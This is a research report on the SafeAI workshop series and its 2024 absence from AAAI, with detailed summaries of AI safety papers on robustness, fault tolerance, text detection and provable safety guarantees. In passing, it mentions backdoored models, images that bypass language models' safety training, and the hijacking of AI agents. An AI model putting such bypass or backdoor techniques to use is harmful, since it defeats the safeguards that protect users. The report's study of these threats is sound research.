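# SafeAI in 2024: no workshop at AAAI-24 in Vancouver, and the safety research presented instead

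## What the records show about SafeAI in 2024

SafeAI (the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety) was a research meeting on how to make AI systems safe enough to use. It ran every year from 2019 to 2023 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. AAAI-24, held in Vancouver from 20 to 27 February 2024, had no SafeAI workshop. Its official programme lists 35 other workshops.

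An AAAI conference consists mainly of a large programme of peer-reviewed papers, which AAAI publishes itself. Wooldridge, Dy and Natarajan (2024) edited the volumes for Vancouver. Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, usually a day long, which outside researchers propose and run. In its call for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) expects roughly 25 to 65 people at each workshop and asks would-be organisers for a proposal of about two pages. The conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals, so organisers who have run a workshop before must apply again. AAAI does not publish workshop papers. SafeAI's organisers put theirs in CEUR Workshop Proceedings (CEUR-WS.org), a free online series for papers from such meetings.

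The organisers wanted new ideas on safety engineering, on building ethical considerations into design, and on regulation and standards. In practice, much of the work was safety assurance, which means producing evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first edition took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) grouped its papers under headings such as the safe operation of autonomous systems and safety in automated driving, with one session on new paradigms that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The workshop was held in New York in 2020, online in 2021 (on 8 and 9 February) and 2022, and in Washington in 2023. Xiaowei Huang, José Hernández-Orallo and Mauricio Castillo-Effen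 were among the five editors of the Honolulu volume, and all three also helped edit the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

### The evidence for 2024

AAAI's own list of workshops is the strongest evidence, because AAAI chooses the workshops and assigns their rooms. The list runs from W1 to W35 without a gap and doesn't include SafeAI. Every entry has a description except W15, on "developmental" AI, which is still listed with "Cancelled" before its title. AAAI's room schedule for the two workshop days, 26 and 27 February, also has no slot for SafeAI, and it marks another workshop, W8 on decoding brain activity, as cancelled. If AAAI had accepted SafeAI and the organisers had then withdrawn, it would probably still be listed as cancelled, although AAAI could have removed a workshop and renumbered the rest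 before publishing the list. Neither page shows which proposals AAAI rejected.

AAAI's online magazine later published a collection of workshop reports, in which Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues give the same total of 35 workshops and name all but W15. Some chairs never sent a report, but this does little to weaken the evidence, since the introduction names workshops whether or not their chairs sent one. A bigger weakness is that the list includes W8, which AAAI's schedule marks as cancelled. The names seem to come from the advance programme rather than a record of what took place, so the collection is less of an independent check than it appears.

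The series website is poor evidence that SafeAI ended in 2023. As late as January 2026, the front page of *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* still showed the call for the Washington edition, with abstracts due on 4 November 2022 and full manuscripts a week later. It also still listed speakers as "to be announced" and the programme as yet to come. The organisers seem to have stopped updating the page before the Washington meeting took place, so it would not mention a 2024 edition even if there had been one.

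Publication records are better evidence, but only of whether proceedings were published. The last SafeAI volume found on CEUR is from the Washington workshop, and it appeared on 28 April 2023, about ten weeks after the workshop. The Honolulu volume came out a week before its workshop. A normal delay can't explain why a 2024 volume is still missing in December 2026. dblp, a computer science bibliography, has an entry for Pedroza and colleagues' 2023 proceedings that matches CEUR's, which confirms the details of that volume but provides no information about 2024. Many workshops meet without publishing proceedings, so a 2024 workshop can be ruled out only from AAAI's programme, not from either database.

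It is not known why SafeAI had no 2024 edition or whether its organisers sent AAAI a proposal. No explanation from them has been found. Largely the same people continued to work on the subject, running SafeAI's sister workshop, AISafety, in Jeju, South Korea, that August.

Two workshops at AAAI-24 in Vancouver came close to being safety workshops. Deployable AI, run from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had "Responsible AI" as its theme that year and listed safety, security and privacy together as one of sixteen topics. Responsible Language Models expected about 60 people and covered bias, privacy, robustness and governance in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both met on Monday 26 February in different rooms, so nobody could attend both in full. Of the 35 workshop titles, seven mention language models and none contains the word "safety". Assurance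 for vehicles, aircraft or medical devices, a regular SafeAI topic, had no workshop of its own, although AAAI-24's main programme did have a track for safe, robust and responsible AI.

### Washington 2023, the last edition on record

The fifth SafeAI workshop ran on 13 and 14 February 2023. It received 48 submissions, according to the organisers' summary, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). At least two members of the programme committee reviewed each submission, knowing who had written it. They accepted 17 as full papers (35%) and 11 as posters, for an overall acceptance rate of 58%. The reviewers included engineers and researchers from Airbus, BMW, Renault, Audi and NASA's Ames Research Center, and academics known for work on the long-term risks of AI, such as Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy.

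The papers filled nine sessions, and the format allowed for more criticism than most conferences do. Each full paper had ten minutes and each poster five. Each session had a discussant, whose job was to critique its papers in front of the audience and then join a debate with the speakers.

Going by titles alone, eleven of the 28 papers are about robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs or training data are disturbed, often on purpose. Several, including one that tests chest X-ray classifiers, concern adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Others concern backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model so that it misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. Two of the eleven are on verification, which tries to prove that a model's answer cannot change for any disturbance within a stated range.

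Another fourteen or so papers are broadly about assurance. Four have "assurance" in their titles, including one on assurance cases (structured safety arguments with their evidence) for medical devices that learn. The rest include papers on datasets for driver-assistance systems, monitoring a model while it runs, a taxonomy of causes of AI failures, and detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Another reader might classify a paper or two differently.

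Of the remaining three papers, one is on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards while staying within safety limits. The other two are on working out what the reward should be, one by learning from several human teachers and the other with the help of explanations. These two papers come closest to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

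Alignment had a much larger share of the invited programme. One of the two panels, "On Artificial General Intelligence and AI Alignment", included Russell and Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, and Song-Chun Zhu of Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Beijing institute BIGAI. Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, gave a talk on the foundations of cooperative AI, the study of how AI agents can work with one another and with people. The other half of the invited programme covered engineering. The other panel, on the French programme Confiance.ai for trustworthy AI in industry, included Fateh Kaakai of Thales, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of Valeo and Augustin Lemesle of the French research agency CEA. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains.

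The guests leaned towards alignment and the authors towards engineering, but some guests were also authors. Russell co-wrote the paper on learning rewards from several teachers. Kaakai co-wrote a poster on monitoring, and Khalfaoui co-wrote another on assessing trustworthiness.

No title in the Washington programme mentions a language model. The only generative models named (models that produce content such as text or images) are generative adversarial networks, an older technique for making images, which appear in a study of how well a classifier resists attack. Manuscripts were due on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the absence of language models from the titles doesn't show that the organisers had no interest in chatbots. The programme also doesn't show what the series would have looked like a year later, with submissions written in 2023.

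### Similar names, and the conferences since

Two other events are easy to mistake for a SafeAI workshop in Vancouver. One is the Safe Generative AI Workshop, which met on 15 December 2024 at the Vancouver Convention Centre, where AAAI had held its workshops ten months before. It was part of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference with no tie to AAAI. Its subject was also narrower than SafeAI's. The organisers asked only for work on generative models, on problems such as harmful or biased output, leaks of private data and misplaced confidence in what the models produce. Much of SafeAI's usual material, such as the work on trains and driver-assistance datasets, would have been outside its scope.

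The other event is the "1st Workshop on Safe AI", which its organisers also shorten to SafeAI. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) held it in Rio de Janeiro on 25 July 2025. UAI's *Workshops* (2025) page lists the organisers as Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology and Stiven Schwanz Dias of the aircraft maker Embraer. Neither edited the Honolulu or Washington proceedings, and the "1st" in the name shows that they were starting a separate series. The topics do overlap. The SafeAI site for Rio lists robustness, safe reinforcement learning and AI in safety-critical systems, along with the hijacking of language models and AI agents. The organisers ruled out formal proceedings in their *call for papers*, so there is no CEUR volume for Rio. The SafeAI (2026) organisers scheduled the second workshop for 21 August 2026 in Amsterdam and chose to focus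 it on agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own for long periods.

The SafeAI workshop did not return to AAAI in the two years after Vancouver. AAAI (2024) lists 49 workshops for its 2025 conference in Philadelphia, and SafeAI is not one of them. Unlike in 2024, one workshop did have safety in its title, and it dealt with datasets and evaluators of AI safety. According to MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, it was held on 3 March 2025 and covered standard safety tests and AI governance; MLCommons president Peter Mattson spoke about building an ecosystem for reliable, low-risk AI. Other workshops covered AI governance and, under the title "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", preparation for a world with superintelligence. AAAI also invited papers for a special track on AI alignment in the main programme.

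AIhub, a news site about AI research, lists all 52 workshops at the 2026 conference in Singapore, and SafeAI is again not among them. By then, SafeAI's old subjects were spread across several meetings. One workshop was about how people can trust and control autonomous agents built on language models. Another covered safe and certified AI for health, and a third covered formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verification. Outside the workshops, a session in AAAI's "bridge" programme, which brings separate research communities together, was about making robots and other embodied AI reliable through testing and formal verification.

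## The workshop SafeAI's organisers held in Jeju in August 2024

The 2024 AISafety workshop took place in Jeju on 4 August, as part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). CEUR Workshop Proceedings published the papers on 2 December as volume 3856, *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety 2024)*.

Four people ran the workshop: Gabriel Pedroza of the engineering software company Ansys, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, Xin Cynthia Chen of ETH Zurich and Fabio Arnez of the French research institute CEA LIST. Six others formed a steering committee. At least four of these ten (Pedroza, Huang, José Hernández-Orallo and Mauricio Castillo-Effen) had edited the Washington SafeAI proceedings in 2023, and a fifth, Huascar Espinoza, had edited the first SafeAI volume in 2019.

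The organisers invited papers on topics from safety standards and certification to AGI and corrigibility, meaning whether people can correct a system or shut it down (AISafety, 2024). They required presenters to attend in person. The programme committee accepted eight of the 11 submissions, according to *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). SafeAI in Washington had received 48 submissions and accepted 28, including posters. The organisers don't comment on the size of the Jeju workshop.

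### The invited talks

Two keynote speakers had 45 minutes each, and one invited speaker had 25. Pedroza and colleagues give the talks' titles but not their content, so the talks are better evidence of the organisers' interests than of any particular result.

Konstantin Dmitriev spoke about how aviation regulations on machine learning have evolved, using an end-to-end certification case study. In certification, an aviation authority agrees that a design is safe enough to fly, based on evidence the developer must supply. For ordinary software, the developer first works out how bad each possible failure would be, which determines how strict the process must be. Engineers then write requirements, and much of the evidence consists of tracing each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also show that the tests have exercised the code.

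A neural network breaks this chain because its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain". Testing every line of code proves very little, because the same lines run whether the network is right or wrong. An end-to-end case therefore needs a precise description of the conditions the system will meet, data that cover those conditions, and measured performance on examples kept out of training. The network must also behave the same way on the aircraft's computer as on the computer that trained it. Since some errors will remain, the case also has to show what the rest of the aircraft does when the network is wrong.

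Loïc Cantat gave the other keynote, on the findings of Confiance.ai, the French industry programme that a panel had discussed in Washington. Both keynotes were therefore about getting machine learning into industrial use. Yonah Welker gave the shorter talk, on AI policy and disability. Alignment and cooperative AI had filled half of the invited programme in Washington, but neither appears in any talk title from Jeju. The Jeju workshop also had no separate invited panel.

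### What the eight papers were about

Two of the eight papers concern language models, five are about models that classify images or find objects in them, and one is about privacy. Most of the papers deal with robustness, validation and reliability. None is about reinforcement learning, although the organisers had given it special emphasis that year, and none discusses AGI or corrigibility.

*ReLESS*, by Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, proposes judging any rewrite of machine learning software on accuracy, speed, robustness and interpretability together. In a preliminary test, splitting a digit classifier into modules barely changed its accuracy but raised the running time from 4.2 to 419.3 seconds. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) compared 19,208 training configurations. They found that using separate settings for ordinary training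 and for training against attacks could cut errors on attacked images by up to 43%, although the best separate settings beat the best shared ones by only 5% on average. In *Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Design via Secure MPC*, Lin, Glani and Luo (2024) cut communication delays by 10 to 20% for parties that run a neural network together without revealing their data to one another. *Neural Vicinal Risk Minimization*, by Shon, Koh and colleagues, presents a training method that copes with wrongly labelled images. On a standard ten-class test with a noise rate of 80%, the method reached 85.3% accuracy, against 66.5% for ordinary training.

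### Letting several models vote

N-version programming is an old defence against faulty software in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the part of a self-driving car that recognises objects.

If three models each get 10% of images wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong on the same image. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

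But models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same images. Suppose all three models fail on the same 5% of images, perhaps those with a low sun behind a pedestrian. On the remaining images they err independently, each about 5.3% of the time, so each model's overall error rate is still 10%. The majority is wrong on all of the shared 5%, plus about 0.8% of images where two or more models err by chance. The total is 5.8%, about twice the earlier figure. Adding more models that fail on the same 5% of images could not bring it below 5%.

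Wen and colleagues tested voting in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5. They made a compromised copy of each model by randomly changing some of its parameters, to imitate a hardware fault or an attack. With three models running, the voter accepted a detection if two of them gave the same label and their boxes overlapped almost completely. If no two agreed, the car received no new detection and didn't adjust its speed or course. They ran each set-up ten times. Ranges in the table cover set-ups with different models.

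| Models running | Runs with a collision, out of 10 | Average share of frames in collision | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, healthy | 0 | 0% | none |
| One, compromised | 9 | 71–77% | 89–119 |
| Two, both healthy | 0 | 0% | none |
| Two, one compromised | 6–7 | 55–63% | 64–66 |
| Two, both compromised | 9 | 81% | 64 |
| Three, all healthy | 0 | 0% | none |
| Three, one compromised | 0 | 0% | none |
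| Three, two compromised | 5–7 | 29–33% | 272–335 |
| Three, all compromised | 8 | 57% | 187 |

The most important result is that the car never crashed with three models when one was compromised, whereas it crashed in nine runs out of ten with a compromised model on its own. The difference is large, but it's weak evidence for a safety claim. Two set-ups of this kind give 20 runs without a crash, and a car that crashed one time in ten would still get through 20 runs without crashing about one time in eight.

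When one of two models was compromised, the first crash came earlier on average than with a compromised model alone. A system with two models can detect a disagreement but can't determine which model is right, and in this scenario the car starts close behind another vehicle, so it can't safely go long without a detection.

The experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes the models share. The researchers damaged each copy separately, and the healthy models never caused a crash on this route, so any mistakes they shared never led to one. All three models belong to the YOLOv5 family and received the same camera images. The researchers also assumed that the sensors and the voter always work. They acknowledge that they used one short route on one map and didn't measure the computing resources needed to run three models at once, which matters in a car with limited computing power.

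Later work has addressed some of these gaps. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues studied "rejuvenation", or returning models to a clean state, as a way to keep a majority of them healthy under persistent threats. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) weights models' votes based on confidence and safety, and covers adversarial attacks. These attacks are hard for voting to handle because an image altered to fool one model often fools others too. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) introduces two measures of how reliable a group of voting detectors is.

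### Catching values that are out of range

*Global Clipper* (Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) deals with a smaller kind of damage, in which radiation, heat or an ageing chip flips a single bit during a calculation. The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a number like 0.5 in 32 bits, some of which (the exponent) set its scale. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error like this can spread through a network and make an object detector report objects that aren't there or miss real ones.

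The remedy is a range check. Before deployment, the developers run a fifth of the training data through the model and record the lowest and highest values at selected layers. In use, Global Clipper replaces any value outside those limits with zero. Earlier methods made similar checks only at activation layers, where a network applies a simple function to its intermediate results. That worked well for convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many newer vision systems, use attention to relate all parts of an image to one another, so one bad value can affect all of them. Global Clipper adds checks to the linear layers inside the attention blocks, where the network multiplies its inputs by learned weights.

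The team simulated bit flips in two transformer detectors and two convolutional ones, on three image datasets, for about 3.3 million model runs. They counted a detection as faulty if the flip changed the number of missed or invented objects, or produced an invalid number. On a transformer called DINO-DETR, Global Clipper cut the rate of faulty detections to nearly 0% when the flip hit an intermediate value, and to under about 3% when it hit a stored weight. The abstract's claim of a reduction to 0% therefore fits only faults in intermediate values. On one driving dataset, weight faults lowered the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 86.9 to 81.6, and Global Clipper restored it.

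The method worked less well on a second transformer, Lite-DETR. The team used a hybrid for that model, which still sets out-of-range values to zero in the activation layers but caps them at the nearest limit in the attention layers. With the hybrid, faulty detections from flips in intermediate values fell from 4.5% to 0.5%.

A range check can't catch a wrong value that lies within the normal range. Voting among three models could catch some of these errors, so a vehicle might reasonably use both, but range checking takes much less computation. Protecting two of the four linear layers in each attention block, along with the activation layers, worked about as well as protecting all four. The team flipped only the sign and exponent bits, nine of the 32, so the percentages describe the flips most likely to do harm. They also come from software simulation rather than failing chips.

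### Recognising unfamiliar text

The organisers put the two language papers in a session on the safety of generative AI, but only one deals with AI-written text. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, worked with news stories and film reviews, using BERT, an older language model that developers mostly use to analyse text rather than write it. "Out-of-distribution" text is unlike the text a model was trained on. A classifier will still give an answer for it, often a bad one, so a warning would be useful.

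The method applies topological data analysis, which studies how things are connected rather than their exact positions, to BERT's attention. For each piece of text, BERT produces 144 attention maps, tables of how strongly each word (or part of a word) draws on every other. The researchers turned each map into a network of points representing the words. The distance between two words is 1 minus the larger of the two attention weights, so they are close if either draws strongly on the other. The researchers connected the points from closest to farthest and recorded when separate clusters merged and when loops appeared and closed. Twelve numbers summarise each map, and the detector flags a new text if its combined numbers are far from those for familiar texts.

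Familiar text meant politics and entertainment stories from HuffPost. The table shows how much unfamiliar text the detector wrongly accepted when it was set to accept 95% of familiar text, so lower is better. The baseline is BERT's usual numerical summary of a text. Fine-tuning means further training, here on sorting the HuffPost stories into their two categories. All figures use the distance to the fifth-nearest familiar text.

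| Unfamiliar text | Topology | Baseline | Topology, fine-tuned | Baseline, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 9% | 88% | 8% | 92% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 89% | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| HuffPost business news | 93% | 92% | 92% | 43% |

The topological method was very good at spotting film reviews but nearly useless on other news. Pollano and colleagues say this is because topology reflects the structure of a text, and one of the reviews it flagged most confidently was a rambling string of fragments joined by dots. The baseline reflects meaning, so it mistook film reviews for entertainment news. The new method fails when the topic changes but the style of writing doesn't, which may be the more likely problem in practice. The researchers suggest combining the two methods but didn't test a combination.

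### Detecting AI-written text without the prompt

Many detectors of AI-written text need no training of their own. They use a language model to calculate how probable each word is, on the theory that AI systems choose probable words more consistently than people do. But a word's probability depends on the text before it. An unusual name in a summary, for example, is improbable on its own but quite predictable when the model also has the article being summarised. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) measured how much worse detectors perform without the prompt, meaning the instruction and material the user gave the AI.

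They had Llama 2, a chatbot model from Meta, write summaries, and compared these with 200 human-written texts from a news dataset. They scored ten detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-written text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without the prompt, DetectGPT, a well-known detector, scored 0.453, and the best of the ten, Binoculars, scored 0.877. With the prompt, all ten scored at least 0.93, and DetectGPT scored 1.000.

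The design favours the second condition, though, because the researchers added the prompt only to the AI-written texts. The prompt contained the article, and a human-written summary would also look more predictable if it were scored after the article it summarises. Some of the improvement may therefore come from treating the two groups differently. The near-perfect scores also don't show how well a teacher or editor could do, since someone checking an unknown text rarely has the prompt and doesn't know which texts to add it to.

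The poor scores without the prompt don't depend on that choice and are the more useful result, although they come from one writing task and one text generator. Some detectors compare a text with altered copies of itself, and extra copies helped only up to a point. A faster version of DetectGPT scored 0.821 with ten copies and 0.819 with 10,000. RADAR, a detector trained to detect generated text, scored 0.939 on the same task without seeing the prompt.

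Later evidence also suggests that context matters, even when it isn't the original prompt. *Glimpse* (2024) tested several manually written prompts. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, detection accuracy ranged from 73% with an empty prompt to 97% with the best one. With GPT-3.5, the range was only 91% to 96%.

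## Mathematical guarantees in the AAAI-24 safety track

About five months before the Jeju workshop, AAAI-24 included a Safe, Robust and Responsible AI track in its main peer-reviewed programme. The track published 109 papers, nearly four times as many as SafeAI had accepted in Washington the year before. Some contain mathematical guarantees that a system will fail no more often than a stated limit, provided certain assumptions hold.

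AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* asked for research on the safety of AI systems, and for algorithms that can analyse or guarantee their own safety or that of other systems. Eleven of its twelve topics were general, such as safe control, formal methods and fairness, and the twelfth covered problems specific to generative AI. The five co-chairs were Chuchu Fan of MIT, Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon. The track began at AAAI-23 as Safe and Robust AI, according to AI-CARING, a US research institute. By 2026 the conference's two special tracks were on social impact and AI alignment, as a copy of the call in MyHuiban's *Información de la conferencia* shows.

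Workshop papers often present early results, while main-programme papers are usually the final version of the research. Selection for the main programme is also stricter. AAAI reviewed the 2024 submissions in two phases, rejected some after the first, and let authors respond to their reviews before the final decision. The year before, it had assigned two reviewers to each paper in the first phase and at least two more to those that got through. Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2024 Venue Overview* lists 2,342 acceptances from 9,862 submissions across the conference, or 24%. The rate at SafeAI in Washington was 58%. Reviewers can check a proof by reading it but don't usually rerun experiments.

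### What the 109 papers are about

AAAI's list of accepted papers for the track has 109 titles. dblp's *38th AAAI 2024* records the same 109 papers in the final proceedings, with one or two small changes to the wording of titles.

The following count assigns each paper to one group by its title alone. The generative group includes papers with titles about models that write text or make images. The autonomy and verification group includes those with titles about reinforcement learning (or the decision models behind it), control, driving, or proofs about neural networks.

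The generative group has 14 papers, including one on images that bypass language models' safety training. The autonomy and verification group has 27, of which 17 are on reinforcement learning and decision models, five on verifying neural networks, four on control and one on driving. Xiaowei Huang, an organiser of both SafeAI and AISafety, co-wrote two of the 17. Most of the other 68 papers deal with robustness to attacks, privacy, fairness or explaining a model's decisions.

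The count leaves out ten doubtful titles. Five might belong with generative models, including one on testing models that translate computer code and one on bias in image captions. The other five might belong with autonomy and verification, including one on spotting anomalies in street scenes and one on verifying decision trees, which are not neural networks. Even if the count included all five doubtful generative titles and none of the others, autonomy and verification would still lead by 27 to 19.

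A paper's subject is also not always clear from its title. The first paper described below tests its method on pedestrians and a fighter jet, but its title mentions neither, so it is counted among the 68. The 14 also leave out work on generative AI safety in other tracks, such as a computer vision paper that used a vision-language model to obscure unsafe parts of images.

### Predicting where a pedestrian will be

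A self-driving car has to predict where pedestrians will walk, and its predictions are always a little wrong. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose a developer has 99 past errors, each the distance between a predicted position and the true one, and accepts a 10% chance that the next error will exceed the limit. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.6 metres, the car draws a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around its next prediction.

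This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted by size. It is within the limit if it takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the predictor works or how accurate it is, although a less accurate predictor gets bigger circles.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Errors for unrelated pedestrians, recorded under the same conditions, meet this requirement. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, or by about one with 999 errors.

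A car planning its route has the harder task of predicting where the pedestrian will be throughout the next few seconds. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) predicted 20 positions over 2.5 seconds. They wanted a 95% chance that the pedestrian would be inside the circle at all 20 moments. Twenty circles that each work 95% of the time don't guarantee this, because if their failures were independent, all 20 would work only 36% of the time.

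Earlier methods divided the 5% among the 20 moments, so each circle could fail only 0.25% of the time. This keeps the total risk at or below 5%, however the failures are related. But failures tend to occur together, because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will probably leave several circles in a row. Adding up the risks counts each exit as a separate failure, which makes the circles larger than they need to be. This approach also needs at least 399 recorded walks, whereas a single 95% limit needs only 19.

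Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each walk a single score. They multiply the error at each moment by a weight and take the largest result:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α₂₀R₂₀)

Here R₁ is the error at the first moment, α₁ is its weight, and so on. Since each walk has only one score, the basic rule applies again and gives a limit, C, for the score. The radius of the circle at each moment is C divided by that moment's weight. With equal weights, the first circle would be as big as the last, although errors are much smaller at the start. An optimisation program therefore finds the weights that make C as small as possible. In one run, the weights fell from 0.211 to 0.012, so the last circle was about 18 times as wide as the first.

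The researchers use one set of recorded walks to choose the weights and another to calculate C. If they used the same walks for both, the weights would fit those walks better than a new walk, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

The tests used simulated pedestrians and the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with 100 random splits of the data in each case. The table shows how often all the predictions in a sequence were within their limits, against a target of 95%. Figures above the target are not better, because they come from larger circles, which leave a car less room to drive.

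| Test | Cleaveland and colleagues' method | Dividing the 5% among the moments |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 moments | 95.58% | 99.45% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 moments | 95.3% | 99.3% |

In both tests, the data for setting the limits and the data for checking them came from the same source, so exchangeability held by design. It could easily fail on a real street, where a car that brakes or swerves because of its predictions also changes how people walk around it. New walks will then differ from the recorded ones, so the 95% figure no longer applies, and the method does not detect this. Other versions of conformal prediction adjust the limit as new errors come in, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, which Cleaveland and colleagues consider too weak for self-driving cars.

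Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose 4% of them are running children, and the circles always fail for them but work 99% of the time for everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%.

### Learning from yes-or-no safety feedback

A reinforcement learning system chooses actions, and it may do something dangerous while it is still learning. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) considers an agent that finds out only whether each action was safe or unsafe, which is often all a human supervisor can tell it. The agent doesn't know in advance how its surroundings will respond, and the response is partly random. The guarantee is that, with high probability, every action from the current one to the end of the task will be safe.

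This is much harder to guarantee than the safety of the next action. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h, one metre from a brick wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but even a Formula One driver would have no safe action left. They say that earlier work on yes-or-no feedback, including Bennett, Misra and Kallus's *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), avoided this problem by assuming that the agent always knows of a safe action.

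The new method requires four other assumptions. The first is that a formula combines known features of the situation, such as speed and distance, into a safety score, using weights that the agent has to learn. The second is that a smooth curve converts this score into a probability. The third is that similar situations and actions have similar features. The fourth is that the agent already has a cautious policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, which limits how much the situation can change in one step. If the agent departs from that policy, the possible change can grow only in proportion to the departure.

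Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of its current safety score and subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the task. It can take the action if the result is still above a threshold. Suppose the estimate is 10, the threshold is 7, and 40 steps remain. If the score could fall by 0.05 per step even under the cautious policy, it could fall by 2 in total, leaving 1 point above the threshold. The agent can use that point to depart from the cautious policy in search of more reward.

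The threshold has to be strict because small risks add up. For a 95% chance that 50 actions in a row are all safe, each one must have about a 99.9% chance of being safe. The main theorem's formula for this seems to contain a misprint, because as printed, the overall risk would rise as each action became safer.

Wachi and colleagues tested the method in 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. The agent took 50 steps and moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time. The table gives reward as a fraction of what an agent earned by ignoring safety.

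| Agent | Reward | Average number of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Assumes a linear safety formula | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| New method | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The new method earned less reward than the agent that checked only the next action, but it never took an unsafe action. That is strong evidence that looking ahead helps in these grids. It doesn't show that the risk is zero, because a method that failed in 3% of grids would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 grids without a failure.

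The linear agent shows what can happen when an assumption is wrong. It is based on an earlier method that has its own guarantee but assumes a linear safety formula. The formula in these grids was not linear, and the agent took almost as many unsafe actions as the one that moved at random. The new method had the right type of formula because the researchers generated the grids to fit it, but outside a simulation nobody can be sure that the type is right.

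The cautious policy is another weak point. Driving slowly can be dangerous on a motorway, and other cars can change the situation quickly whatever the agent does. If the situation can change faster than the developers assumed, the agent subtracts too little and may end up with no safe action. In long tasks, the possible fall in the score grows with every remaining step, so an agent would need a very large safety margin at the start to be allowed to do anything.

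### Mapping where a neural network is safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that are already trained. A standard formal verification tool reports either that a network is safe for every input in a range or that at least one input breaks the safety rule. This result doesn't distinguish a network with a tiny flaw from one that is wrong half the time. The researchers wanted to map the inputs for which a network is safe. They show that finding an exact map is at least as hard as counting every unsafe input, a type of problem for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method.

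Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, starts with a "box", a range of values for each input, and tests random inputs from it. If the network's outputs are all safe or all unsafe, the method labels the whole box accordingly. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The safe map excludes any box that is still mixed at that size.

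Marzari and colleagues tested 3,500 random inputs per box. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, each random input would have less than a 99.5% chance of being safe. The chance that all 3,500 were safe would then be less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, there is more than a 99.9% chance that every box on the safe map is at least 99.5% safe.

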